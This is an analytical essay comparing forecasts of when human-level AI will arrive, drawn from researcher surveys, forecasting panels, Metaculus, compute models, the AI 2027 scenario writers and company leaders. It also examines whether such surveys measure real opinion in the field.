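The strongest reply to the point about the slowest task is that progress on one task affects progress on others. If AI systems do most of the research on robotics, robots will be able to wire a house sooner. AI Impacts has asked researchers about a broader version of this argument, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in both 2022 and 2023 thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. Someone who accepts it should give much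 more weight to the forecasting errors about mathematics and software than someone who expects robotics to progress independently.

Accurate benchmark forecasts don't show that a date for human-level AI is right either. The AI Digest respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for HLMI was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* raises the idea that the first fact supports the second, but calls this inference naive. It describes HLMI as AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical tasks such as wiring and laundry. Even for cognitive tasks, the inference works only if benchmark scores are a good measure of how far AI still is from human level. Epoch AI points out that this question is what divides Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued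 that human-level AI is decades away.

Readers can reasonably move the researchers' dates earlier for work that a machine can do entirely on a computer, perhaps halving the predicted wait. The case for so large a correction to the dates for HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, depends on assuming that AI research will speed up robotics. The case is weaker still for FAOL, because respondents seem to have been thinking of a last job that would be automated long after the rest, and no predicted date for automating such a job has passed yet.

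## How the surveys compare with other sources of forecasts

The surveyed researchers' date of 2047 is one of many forecasts for something like human-level AI. Expert panels, forecasting websites, modellers, scenario writers and the heads of AI companies have published others, and the dates they gave in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050. These sources use different evidence and have different incentives to be accurate or to give early dates. They also disagree about what has to happen for a forecast to count as correct.

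### Asking groups of people

AI Impacts offers each researcher $50 regardless of the quality of their answers, so the payment gives them no reason to exaggerate and little reason to think hard. The results are also sensitive to how the questions are worded. New results come slowly, and the forecast of human-level AI by 2047 is already three years old.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead puts its LEAP questions to a chosen panel every month. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's dates for AGI, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The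 system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

The panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They also gave the year in which they would expect this agreement if it happened. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

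The year 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. To find when AGI is as likely as not, a reader needs the year in which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. On a straight line between 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, that is 2057 or 2058. (This is rough, because it treats the medians of separate answers as one person's view.)

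The date is also partly a forecast of opinion. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks most colleagues will take five years to acknowledge it, should answer 2040. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute at first left out this dependence on opinion when it reported a different LEAP question.

A fixed panel measures change better than a fresh sample because the same people answer twice. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But panels are small, someone has to choose the members, and LEAP's experts disagree widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that on the question about Millennium Prize problems, the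 most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

Superforecasters used to expect AGI later than experts did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Hadshar, writing with the institute, the tournament rewarded both accurate predictions and arguments that improved other people's predictions. For one question, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The superforecasters put it at 20.5%, while the 12 to 15 experts who answered put it at 45.5%. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

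By 2026 the order had reversed slightly on LEAP. Its superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than its experts did. Whichever group gives earlier dates, superforecasters' skill may not carry over to AGI, because they earned their reputation on shorter-run questions and forecasts about 2050 can't be scored for many years.

Metaculus lets anyone forecast and combines the answers into a figure that changes as people update. In late October 2025, the combined forecast for its main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), was June 2033, from about 1,800 forecasters. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives a 50% chance by 2033 and a 25% chance by 2029 as of February 2026. Both dates had moved two years later over the previous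 year.

Forecasters on Metaculus can react to news within hours, but their dates can change by many years. The site has another question about a weaker form of AGI, which covers tasks a typical college graduate can do easily. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the date for weak AGI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The forecasters decide for themselves whether to take part, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI. They compete for accuracy scores, but the main question stays open until 2200 unless AGI arrives first.

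### Calculating a date

Some forecasters use models to estimate the date. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then projected when somebody could afford it. Her median estimate was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

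A model like this still depends on the inputs people choose. According to Hadshar, the tournament's organisers kept Cotra's estimate of the computing required but replaced some of her other inputs with superforecasters' predictions. This lowered the chance that enough computing would be affordable by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. Cotra expected the model's probabilities to be too high in the very short term, because data and testing might delay AI, and too low in the long term, because researchers might find another way to develop it.

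Other models extrapolate from trends in what AI can do. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates when AI will become an "automated coder", so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group first based its estimates on METR's time horizons, which measure the coding tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough.

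The choice of required time horizon can move the forecast date by months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He also estimated that the time horizon doubles every four months. Going from one year to three takes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, so on a steady trend the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months.

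The group now prefers to work from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It subtracts one from the uplift, estimates how often the result doubles, and extends that trend to the level of an automated coder. Somebody still has to decide what that level is. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, the uplift will be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months.

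Modellers have a reason to be careful because they publish their assumptions, and critics can find mistakes. But a model with many adjustable inputs can end up confirming what its builder already believed.

### Scenario writers and company leaders

A scenario describes one way the future might go, so its date is not necessarily the writers' best estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo, the lead author, considered 2027 the single most likely year for an explosion in AI's abilities. His median had already moved to 2028, and other members of the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. The most likely year often comes before the median because the rest of the probability stretches over many later years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about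 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

In November 2026 the group published forecasts much closer to the scenario. Lifland and colleagues now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a level they also describe as the ability to automate all white-collar work.

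The group's biggest reason for its early dates was METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR's best guess is a factor of two, but it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. If the factor is 1.3, much of the case for such early dates would probably disappear. The group argues in the same post for an industry-wide pause, and people who want urgent action have a reason to emphasise early dates. But someone who sincerely expected such AI in 2027 might well ask for a pause, so this does not make the group's dates wrong.

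The heads of AI companies know about systems that nobody outside their companies has seen, but they seldom explain how they arrive at their dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in early 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* included company leaders among the credible forecasters who expected AGI within one to four years.

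Early dates help AI companies raise money, and people who doubt that AGI is near are unlikely to end up running one. One commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that company leaders keep moving their predictions so that the breakthrough is always the same number of years away. This is easy to do when they don't define AGI or give a probability. Their forecasts are still worth considering because they have access to the newest evidence.

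### The dates side by side

The table lists the most recent forecast found for each source and includes the 2022 tournament for comparison. Dates are for a 50% chance unless otherwise noted.

| Source | Collected | Date | What has to arrive | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, HLMI | October 2023 | 2047 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Yes |
| AI researchers, FAOL | October 2023 | 2116 | The same for every occupation | Yes |
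| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Most panellists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals, at up to five times the cost | No |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | The same | No |
| 2022 tournament, experts | By October 2022 | 2046 | One system passes four tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and game-playing | No |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | By October 2022 | 2060 | The same | No |
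| Metaculus | February 2026 | 2033 | One system meets four conditions, including robotic abilities | Yes |
| Cotra's estimate | 2022 | 2040 | AI with the impact of the Industrial Revolution | Not specified |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate white-collar work | No |
| Company leaders | Early 2026 | 2027 to 2030, no probability given | No common definition | Unclear |

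### How much the definitions explain

The same kind of people give different dates when the target is defined differently. On 31 October 2022, Metaculus forecasters put weak AGI in 2028 and strong AGI, which includes robotic abilities, in 2040. Robotics may not account for the whole twelve-year gap, because the strong version is also harder in other ways.

After the 2022 tournament ended, the organisers asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The superforecasters said 13% and the experts 25%. The two groups had earlier given higher chances, 20.5% and 45.5%, that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, even though that deadline was twenty years sooner. More people answered the later question, and they had no incentives for accuracy, but the most likely reason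 for so large a drop is that the two questions asked about different things.

However, whether a definition includes physical work explains very little of the difference between sources. Leaving it out makes the target easier, so the forecast date should be earlier. LEAP's definition leaves it out and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person. Yet the LEAP experts' date of 2050 is later than the 2047 date for HLMI, which must be able to wire a house and be cheaper than human workers. It is also seventeen years later than the date from Metaculus, whose definition requires robotic abilities.

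LEAP's forecast differs even more from the AI Futures Project's. Neither definition includes physical work, and the AI Futures Project sets the higher standard, since AI has to beat the top experts. Yet its forecast is centred on roughly the end of 2027, about one year away at publication, while LEAP's experts put their date about 24 years away. The need for a majority of the panel to agree might account for a few years of the gap, and so might the news between May and November. But the news can't account for most of it, because even in August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI could replace the best human researchers before 2029.

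The forecasts seem to differ mainly because of who is answering and what they believe about the pace of progress. The 2022 tournament shows this, because its experts and superforecasters answered the same question with the same definition and their forecasts were still fourteen years apart.

Comparisons of forecasts can easily get the definitions wrong. 80,000 Hours lists the tournament's superforecasters as using the Metaculus definition, which includes robotics. But the question that Hadshar reprints doesn't require a robot. A system has to pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an Atari game quickly. The superforecasters gave a later date than Metaculus for an easier target, so the two disagreed more than the 80,000 Hours review suggests. *Forecasting AGI* similarly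 suggests that predictions on Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, may differ only because their criteria do.

### Whether agreement strengthens the signal

The sources give different dates, but their forecasts have mostly moved in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted earlier. It argues that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal", though it adds that all the methods have significant limitations. The argument depends on the methods being independent, which is doubtful.

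Suppose that each of three forecasting methods has a 90% chance of producing earlier dates than before if human-level AI has come closer, and a 50% chance if people have only become more excited about AI. A reader who starts with even odds between these explanations then sees the dates from all three methods move earlier. If the methods are independent, the odds that AI has come closer rise to (0.9 ÷ 0.5)³, or about 5.8 to 1, a probability of 85%. If all three only reflect the same news, they count as one method, and the odds rise to only 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%.

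The same applies to averaging dates from several sources. If the sources are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then n sources are worth only this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Seven sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.75 independent sources, and with a correlation of 0.8 they are worth 1.2. Adding more sources hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent sources can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Nobody can measure ρ for arrival dates yet, because the errors are still unknown, but there are good reasons to think it is high.

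The best evidence of how forecasts draw on one another comes from the 2022 tournament, where teams wrote down their reasons. One team cited the AI Impacts survey, including its dates of 2059 and 2061, along with Metaculus and Cotra's revised estimate. It also cited a summary by the writer Holden Karnofsky that combined expert views with Cotra's model. A team member who gave weight to both Karnofsky and Cotra counted Cotra's model twice. The same team suggested that it "may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question. Deferring may be sensible for an individual forecaster, but it makes the group's answer less useful as a check on the people it deferred to.

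Some forecasters also contributed to more than one source. Eli Lifland helped lead Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters that published AGI dates in 2022 and 2023, and then worked on *AI 2027*. Todd, the LEAP panellist who scored the different groups, had earlier written about AGI dates for 80,000 Hours. The AI Futures Project uses METR's measurements in its models, and LEAP's panellists forecast what those measurements will be.

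The calculations in the AI Futures Project's November update give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for AI that can replace the best researchers, but they are not fully independent. Most of them use METR's estimate, Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its own research, or people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. If those reports overstate the speedup, as Lifland and colleagues say they may, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

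Shared evidence can still be good evidence. ChatGPT was a real advance, and forecasters who ignored it would have been less accurate. But counting it separately for the survey, Metaculus and a model overstates the evidence. The shifts in the three forecasts may still be partly independent, because the researchers surveyed in 2023 had technical knowledge that most Metaculus forecasters lacked, and hardware prices don't depend on what anyone has read about AGI. A shift in all three is therefore stronger evidence than a shift in one, but probably much weaker than three independent shifts would be.

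### What an independent check would look like

An independent check would need evidence or forecasters that existing forecasts had not already influenced. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, and having forecasters work outside the companies whose future they predict. That would help with incentives and blind spots, but new forecasters who start by reading the existing forecasts will repeat some of the same errors.

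AI Impacts could check fairly easily whether respondents copy published forecasts by asking which published dates they remember. If people who remember none give much the same answers as the rest, copying is not a serious problem. A panel could split its members at random, giving one half only raw measurements of AI progress and the other half the same measurements plus everyone else's forecasts. The difference between the two groups' dates would show how much people are influenced by each other's forecasts.

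Predictions fixed in advance are the best check on a model, because its builders can't adjust it to fit the result. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published its forecasts, and even the most aggressive gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. The group then calculated from METR's estimate that the speedup was that large. If METR is right, the model failed the check, which suggests that it predicted too slow a speedup. The failure is also a reason to be cautious about its new dates, which the group obtained by keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate.

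A more independent source of evidence would be better still. Trials of robots in ordinary houses, for example, would test the physical tasks included in HLMI, which coding measurements reveal little about. Investment is another possible source because investors lose money when they are wrong, although they also listen to company leaders, and a data centre can be profitable long before AI can do every job.

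### Whether to rank the sources

80,000 Hours concludes that company leaders, AI researchers and forecasters are all too unreliable for their forecasts to rule early arrival in or out. Company leaders have the best view of new systems but a motive to exaggerate, researchers understand the technology but lack forecasting skill, and forecasters have a proven record mainly on short-term questions. 80,000 Hours argues that the lack of consensus is no reason to do nothing, just as passengers should not ignore a warning from 30% of experts that their aeroplane will explode.

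This is a sound reason to prepare for early arrival, but not to give the sources equal weight. A reader who refuses to rank them still has to combine them somehow, and a simple average treats an answer from October 2022 as just as informative as one from November 2026. 80,000 Hours doesn't really weight the sources equally either. It gives some weight to every group, but points out that the tournament's superforecasters answered before ChatGPT and had already been wrong about the growth of computing power.

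The easiest way to rank the sources is by how recent they are, since this requires no view about who is the most capable forecaster. It puts LEAP, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project above the 2023 survey. Ranking by past accuracy also favours sources that expected fast progress, though perhaps only because progress has been fast. Incentives are a reason to trust forecasts less when they come from company leaders and, to a lesser extent, from groups that campaign for a policy.

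The ranking should also depend on the question. For office work over the next two or three years, a forecast that draws on recent measurements deserves more weight than a survey from 2023, even if the forecasters want a pause. LEAP is more useful for seeing how much informed people disagree about the same kind of work. Neither gives a date for machines that can wire a house more cheaply than an electrician. Metaculus covers some robotics, but a system could meet its conditions and still be unable to do most manual jobs. Of the sources in the table, only AI Impacts asks about all physical work and requires machines to do it more cheaply than people, so its dates, though old, remain the most direct evidence on that question.

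## The case for reading the surveys as a measure of field opinion

The surveys may be good evidence of what AI researchers say they believe but weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. Researchers wrongly expected machines to need decades more to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, and their HLMI date changes a good deal with the wording of the question. But the surveys can still show what the field thinks, even when the field is wrong.

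The survey records what researchers say they believe. It covers people who had published at certain venues and replied to an email, and who wrote down their answers within a few minutes in a particular month. It is harder to know whether they already held those beliefs the day before.

Some survey teams describe their own work as a measure of opinion. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, and argues that surveys which ask for predictions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the same team, says the value of the answers lies "not in their predictive power" but in what they reveal about how people close to the technology see its risks. Those people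 also have a lot of influence over how AI develops, so their opinions are worth knowing even if mistaken.

### Claims the answers can test

A few people who say they believe something are enough to disprove the claim that nobody in their field believes it. Katja Grace makes this argument against the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, so about 1,350 people gave 5% or more. Even if all of the nearly 15,700 researchers who did not reply put the chance at zero, those 1,350 would make up about 7% of everyone AI Impacts reached.

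By the same arithmetic, the survey can establish little about majorities without further assumptions. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered 5% or more, the share would be about 93%. To narrow the range between 7% and 93%, a reader has to assume that the people who didn't reply resemble those who did. AI Impacts found the same 5% median among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This gives the assumption some support, despite the worry that people who are anxious about AI are keener to take part.

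Dates can disprove claims about field opinion in the same way. In October 2023, roughly 130 researchers, 15% of those who gave a number of years for HLMI, put the 50% chance seven years away or less. A claim at the time that no serious researcher expected human-level AI by 2030 was therefore wrong, whether or not it arrives by then. Another 15% put the 50% chance at least fifty years away, so it was also wrong to write that the whole field thought human-level AI was close.

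Repeated surveys can also show opinion changing. For example, the HLMI date moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and constant wording and similar samples are enough to establish that change.

Comparisons between groups can be useful even when nobody can check the answers. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI would have subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined this as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling, and used both answer formats, as AI Impacts did. Scientists have no agreed test for subjective experience, so the forecasts might never be scored.

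| Median answer, May 2024 | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has subjective experience now | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year of a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it never happens | 10% | 25% |

The researchers' dates did not differ significantly from the public's, although the public gave a higher chance to "never". They disagreed much more about policy. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of researchers. Support for immediate regulation was 66% among the public and 41% among researchers. A government that consulted only AI researchers would get a fair idea of the public's dates but not of the policies the public wants. The responses show this whether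 or not 2050 is a good estimate.

### What researchers believe about one another

Researchers can be wrong about what others in their field believe, and surveys are one of the few ways to find out. The best example is the NLP Community Metasurvey, which Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) describe in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* In May and June 2022, 480 people in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, gave their opinions on a list of contested statements. For many of the statements, they also guessed what share of the community would agree.

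Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, they guessed that 47% would agree. They also overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks and underestimated how many valued linguistic structure, inductive bias (built-in assumptions that help a model learn), and contributions from other disciplines.

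A mistake like this can affect what people work on. A doctoral student who thinks half the field expects scaling to solve everything may drop a project on grammar, or keep quiet about doubts that most colleagues share. The survey could correct the student's impression of the field even if the majority was wrong about scaling. (Progress since 2022 suggests that the 17% may have been closer to the truth, but this does not make the measurement of opinion any worse.)

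Dreksler and colleagues also asked people to guess the median answers. Both researchers and the public tended to guess earlier dates than people had given, though each group estimated its own median accurately in the format that asked for years. Like the NLP researchers, they seem to have overestimated how bullish others were about AI. They may have judged others by public predictions, which tend to be earlier than survey answers.

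Professional norms can have the opposite effect. AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of 24 researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, recounts how the field went through several "winters" after promising too much. AI researchers learned to be careful and to leave speculation about the future to others, such as philosophers. Under this norm, a researcher who privately expects human-level AI within ten years has a reason not to mention it at a conference. A questionnaire lets that researcher state the view without having to defend it to colleagues.

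People sometimes act on what they learn about their colleagues' views. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One of them, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does too. An engineer who would support a slower pace only if many colleagues did needs to know how many of them would.

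A statement signed by 1,171 named people commits them to it, but doesn't show how many of their colleagues saw it and disagreed. A survey with a good sample can estimate the share of researchers who agree, although answering privately doesn't commit them to anything.

### Opinions without a date

Some of the most informative survey questions do not ask for a date. AAAI surveyed its community for a report and received 475 responses. About 20% of the respondents were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 53% were in North America. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

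The question was about current approaches in general, but the headline is only about language models. Two people who answered "unlikely" may also have meant different things by AGI.

The 76% probably describes only some of the 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 36% chose *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the AAAI report. If the share for AGI was somewhere in that range, the figure comes from about 170 to 260 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of five or six percentage points, far too small to put the majority in doubt. The larger uncertainty is about who chose the topic. People who are tired of hearing about AGI might have skipped it, or they might have been especially eager to say that scaling won't work.

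On another AAAI question, 61.8% of those who answered the section on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Today's leading models mostly learn from data instead, so respondents who believe this would naturally doubt that scaling alone is enough.

None of these answers implies a date. Someone who thinks scaling will fail may expect a new idea to succeed within five years, or within fifty. The 76% figure describes how researchers expect AGI to come about, so it isn't evidence that they think AGI is far off, and it doesn't contradict the 2047 date. The researchers answered no later than March 2025.

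Survey answers can depend heavily on whether the question suggests the topic. O'Donovan and colleagues report that when the UCL survey asked respondents to say in their own words what worried them most about AI, only 3% put existential risk first. Yet in the 2023 ESPAI, which mentioned extinction and asked for a probability, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. These results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. To find out whether researchers dismiss a risk, a survey needs to ask about it directly, because an open question measures what comes to mind first.

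The UCL researchers collected their answers in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models, according to Tech Brew (2025). Of the respondents, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In November 2026, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

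The field may have gone from optimism to alarm in two years, but these surveys can't show that because they asked different questions. A person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it to arrive more slowly. How well the November majority represents the field also depends on whom the organisers invited, how many replied, and what answers they could choose from. Many people who would reject "stop" would accept "slow down if other countries do too". Repeating the 2024 question about benefits and risks, or asking researchers the new question again next year, would give better evidence of a change of opinion.

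### Whether there is an opinion to measure

All of this assumes that researchers have opinions for the survey to measure, and political scientists have good reason to doubt such assumptions. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews, with little sign of a trend. Converse concluded that a large part of the public had no real view on the issue and answered more or less at random, and he later called such answers "non-attitudes".

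He reasoned from how the answers changed over time. If people were really changing their minds, their 1956 answers should have predicted their 1958 answers better than their 1960 answers, because more people would have changed their minds by 1960. If most people who changed sides were guessing, the length of the gap should have made no difference. On the question about private business, the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers almost as well as the 1958 ones.

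John Zaller gave a less harsh account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold many half-formed and partly conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Such an answer contains some information about the person, but the question and the week's news also influence it.

Much of what happens in ESPAI fits Zaller's account. Few respondents had thought a great deal about HLMI, and their dates depend heavily on the answer format and on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. His account could easily explain the gap between tasks and occupations. The word "task" may bring to mind essays and computer programs, while a question that comes after others about surgeons and truck drivers brings to mind the things that make a job hard to hand over. If so, neither 2047 nor 2116 is *the* opinion of the field,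 because researchers had not settled on a date before they read the question.

The 5% median for extinction has the same problem. Grace argues that activists did not distort the result, because people who had barely thought about the topic gave the same answer. But if people who can't remember thinking about something give the same figure as everybody else, 5% may just be what people write when they mean "small, but I wouldn't rule it out". The answers about subjective experience raise a similar suspicion, because researchers and members of the public both chose the round years 2030 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance, despite their very different knowledge.

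There are replies to this. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability Converse had found came from vague questions, and that people's underlying views were more stable than their answers. "Every task" is certainly vague. Format does not always matter either, since Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the dates from their two formats once they had fitted curves to the answers. Even there, though, researchers who received the year 2100 put the chance at 70%, while those who received a 90% chance chose 2100. (The people who gave years had no way to answer "never", which may explain some of this.)

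AI Impacts could test whether researchers have settled views by asking the same people twice. Suppose that a share *s* of researchers have a settled date and repeat it exactly, and that everyone else makes up a fresh answer each time from the same range of dates. The correlation between the first and second answers is then *s*. If 500 people answered again after a month and the correlation was 0.4, about 40% of them would have a settled view. This is a simplification, because some people would remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent, and some with a real opinion would round it differently. Still, a correlation of 0.9 would be hard to explain if researchers were making up their answers, and one of 0.2 would make it very hard to keep calling 2047 the opinion of the field.

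Until someone runs that test, it is safest to check whether each use would still work if most respondents had no settled view. The use that suffers most is the one newspapers like best, the statement that AI researchers expect human-level AI by a particular year. That year is not much of a record of what anyone expects if respondents gave it only because they were asked for one, and would have given another on a slightly different questionnaire.

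The surveys can still disprove a claimed consensus, but the answers are weaker evidence that researchers worry about extinction than they seem, since a person who made up 5% on the spot was not worried about it beforehand. They remain good evidence that researchers don't confidently dismiss the risk, because someone who was sure that extinction was impossible would have written 0%. Respondents do give that answer to other questions. At least 15% wrote zero when asked for the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) within 50 years.

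The surveys are also still mostly useful for tracking change, but the change has to be interpreted differently. If people answer from what comes to mind, the fall in the HLMI date shows that different things came to mind after ChatGPT. That is a real fact about the field, but the fall could reverse after a year of disappointing products without anyone having reconsidered when HLMI will arrive.

Random answers cast less doubt on differences between groups than on similarities. In the simple model above, people without a view give the same range of answers in every group, so they shrink any real difference. If only half of each group had a settled date, a true gap of 20 years in the average date would look like 10. AI Impacts finds that researchers with first degrees from Asia expect HLMI about 11 years earlier than others. Random answers are unlikely to have produced this gap and may have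 hidden part of it. Researchers and the public give similar dates for subjective experience, but this is weak evidence that they share an opinion, because their dates could also be similar if neither group had one.

Answers probably reflect real opinions best when the questions are close to researchers' daily work. Someone who trains models for a living has most likely wondered whether larger ones will be enough, and can answer "unlikely" without inventing a number. The AAAI survey also let people with no view on AGI skip the topic, which makes the 76% less representative of the field but a little more likely to reflect actual opinions. However, no one seems to have asked the question about larger models in several wordings, so it could have framing effects as large as those in ESPAI without anybody having noticed.

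### When published expectations change the field

An opinion poll about the future can also change the opinions it measures. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) review sociologists' studies of this process in many technologies in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. Their central argument is that expectations attract money, draw people into a field, and give separate organisations a common schedule. Van Lente and Rip (1998), in *Expectations in Technological Developments*, use the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Once chip makers believed it, each had to plan for the next doubling because it expected its competitors to do so, which helped to keep the trend going.

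Researchers who answer ESPAI have plenty of chances to see earlier results. AI Impacts cites a ranking that put the paper on the 2016 round 16th among the most discussed papers in the world in 2017. The invitation also links to past surveys. AI Impacts says these links do not draw attention to extinction, but respondents who follow them can see the field's earlier dates just before giving their own.

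Copying would make the survey dates lag behind the evidence. Suppose the last published date was 2060 and the evidence now points to 2040, but respondents give equal weight to the two. The next survey's date would be 2050. If the evidence stayed the same and respondents did this again, the following dates would be 2045 and then 2042 or 2043. Each survey would seem to show a new change in opinion, but researchers would only be catching up with evidence that was available at the start. AI Impacts could test for copying by leaving the links out of half of the invitations.

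Some researchers object to the questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who also served on AAAI's panel, argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. He refused to take part in the 2023 survey. If many others did the same, the survey would miss some of the least worried researchers, but AI Impacts thinks few did. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, and most of them probably leave before the third page, where extinction first comes up. But Dietterich's objection concerns the effect on readers as much as on respondents. A headline figure of 5% may persuade people that extinction is a standard concern in the field, and some of those people will be researchers who answer the next survey.

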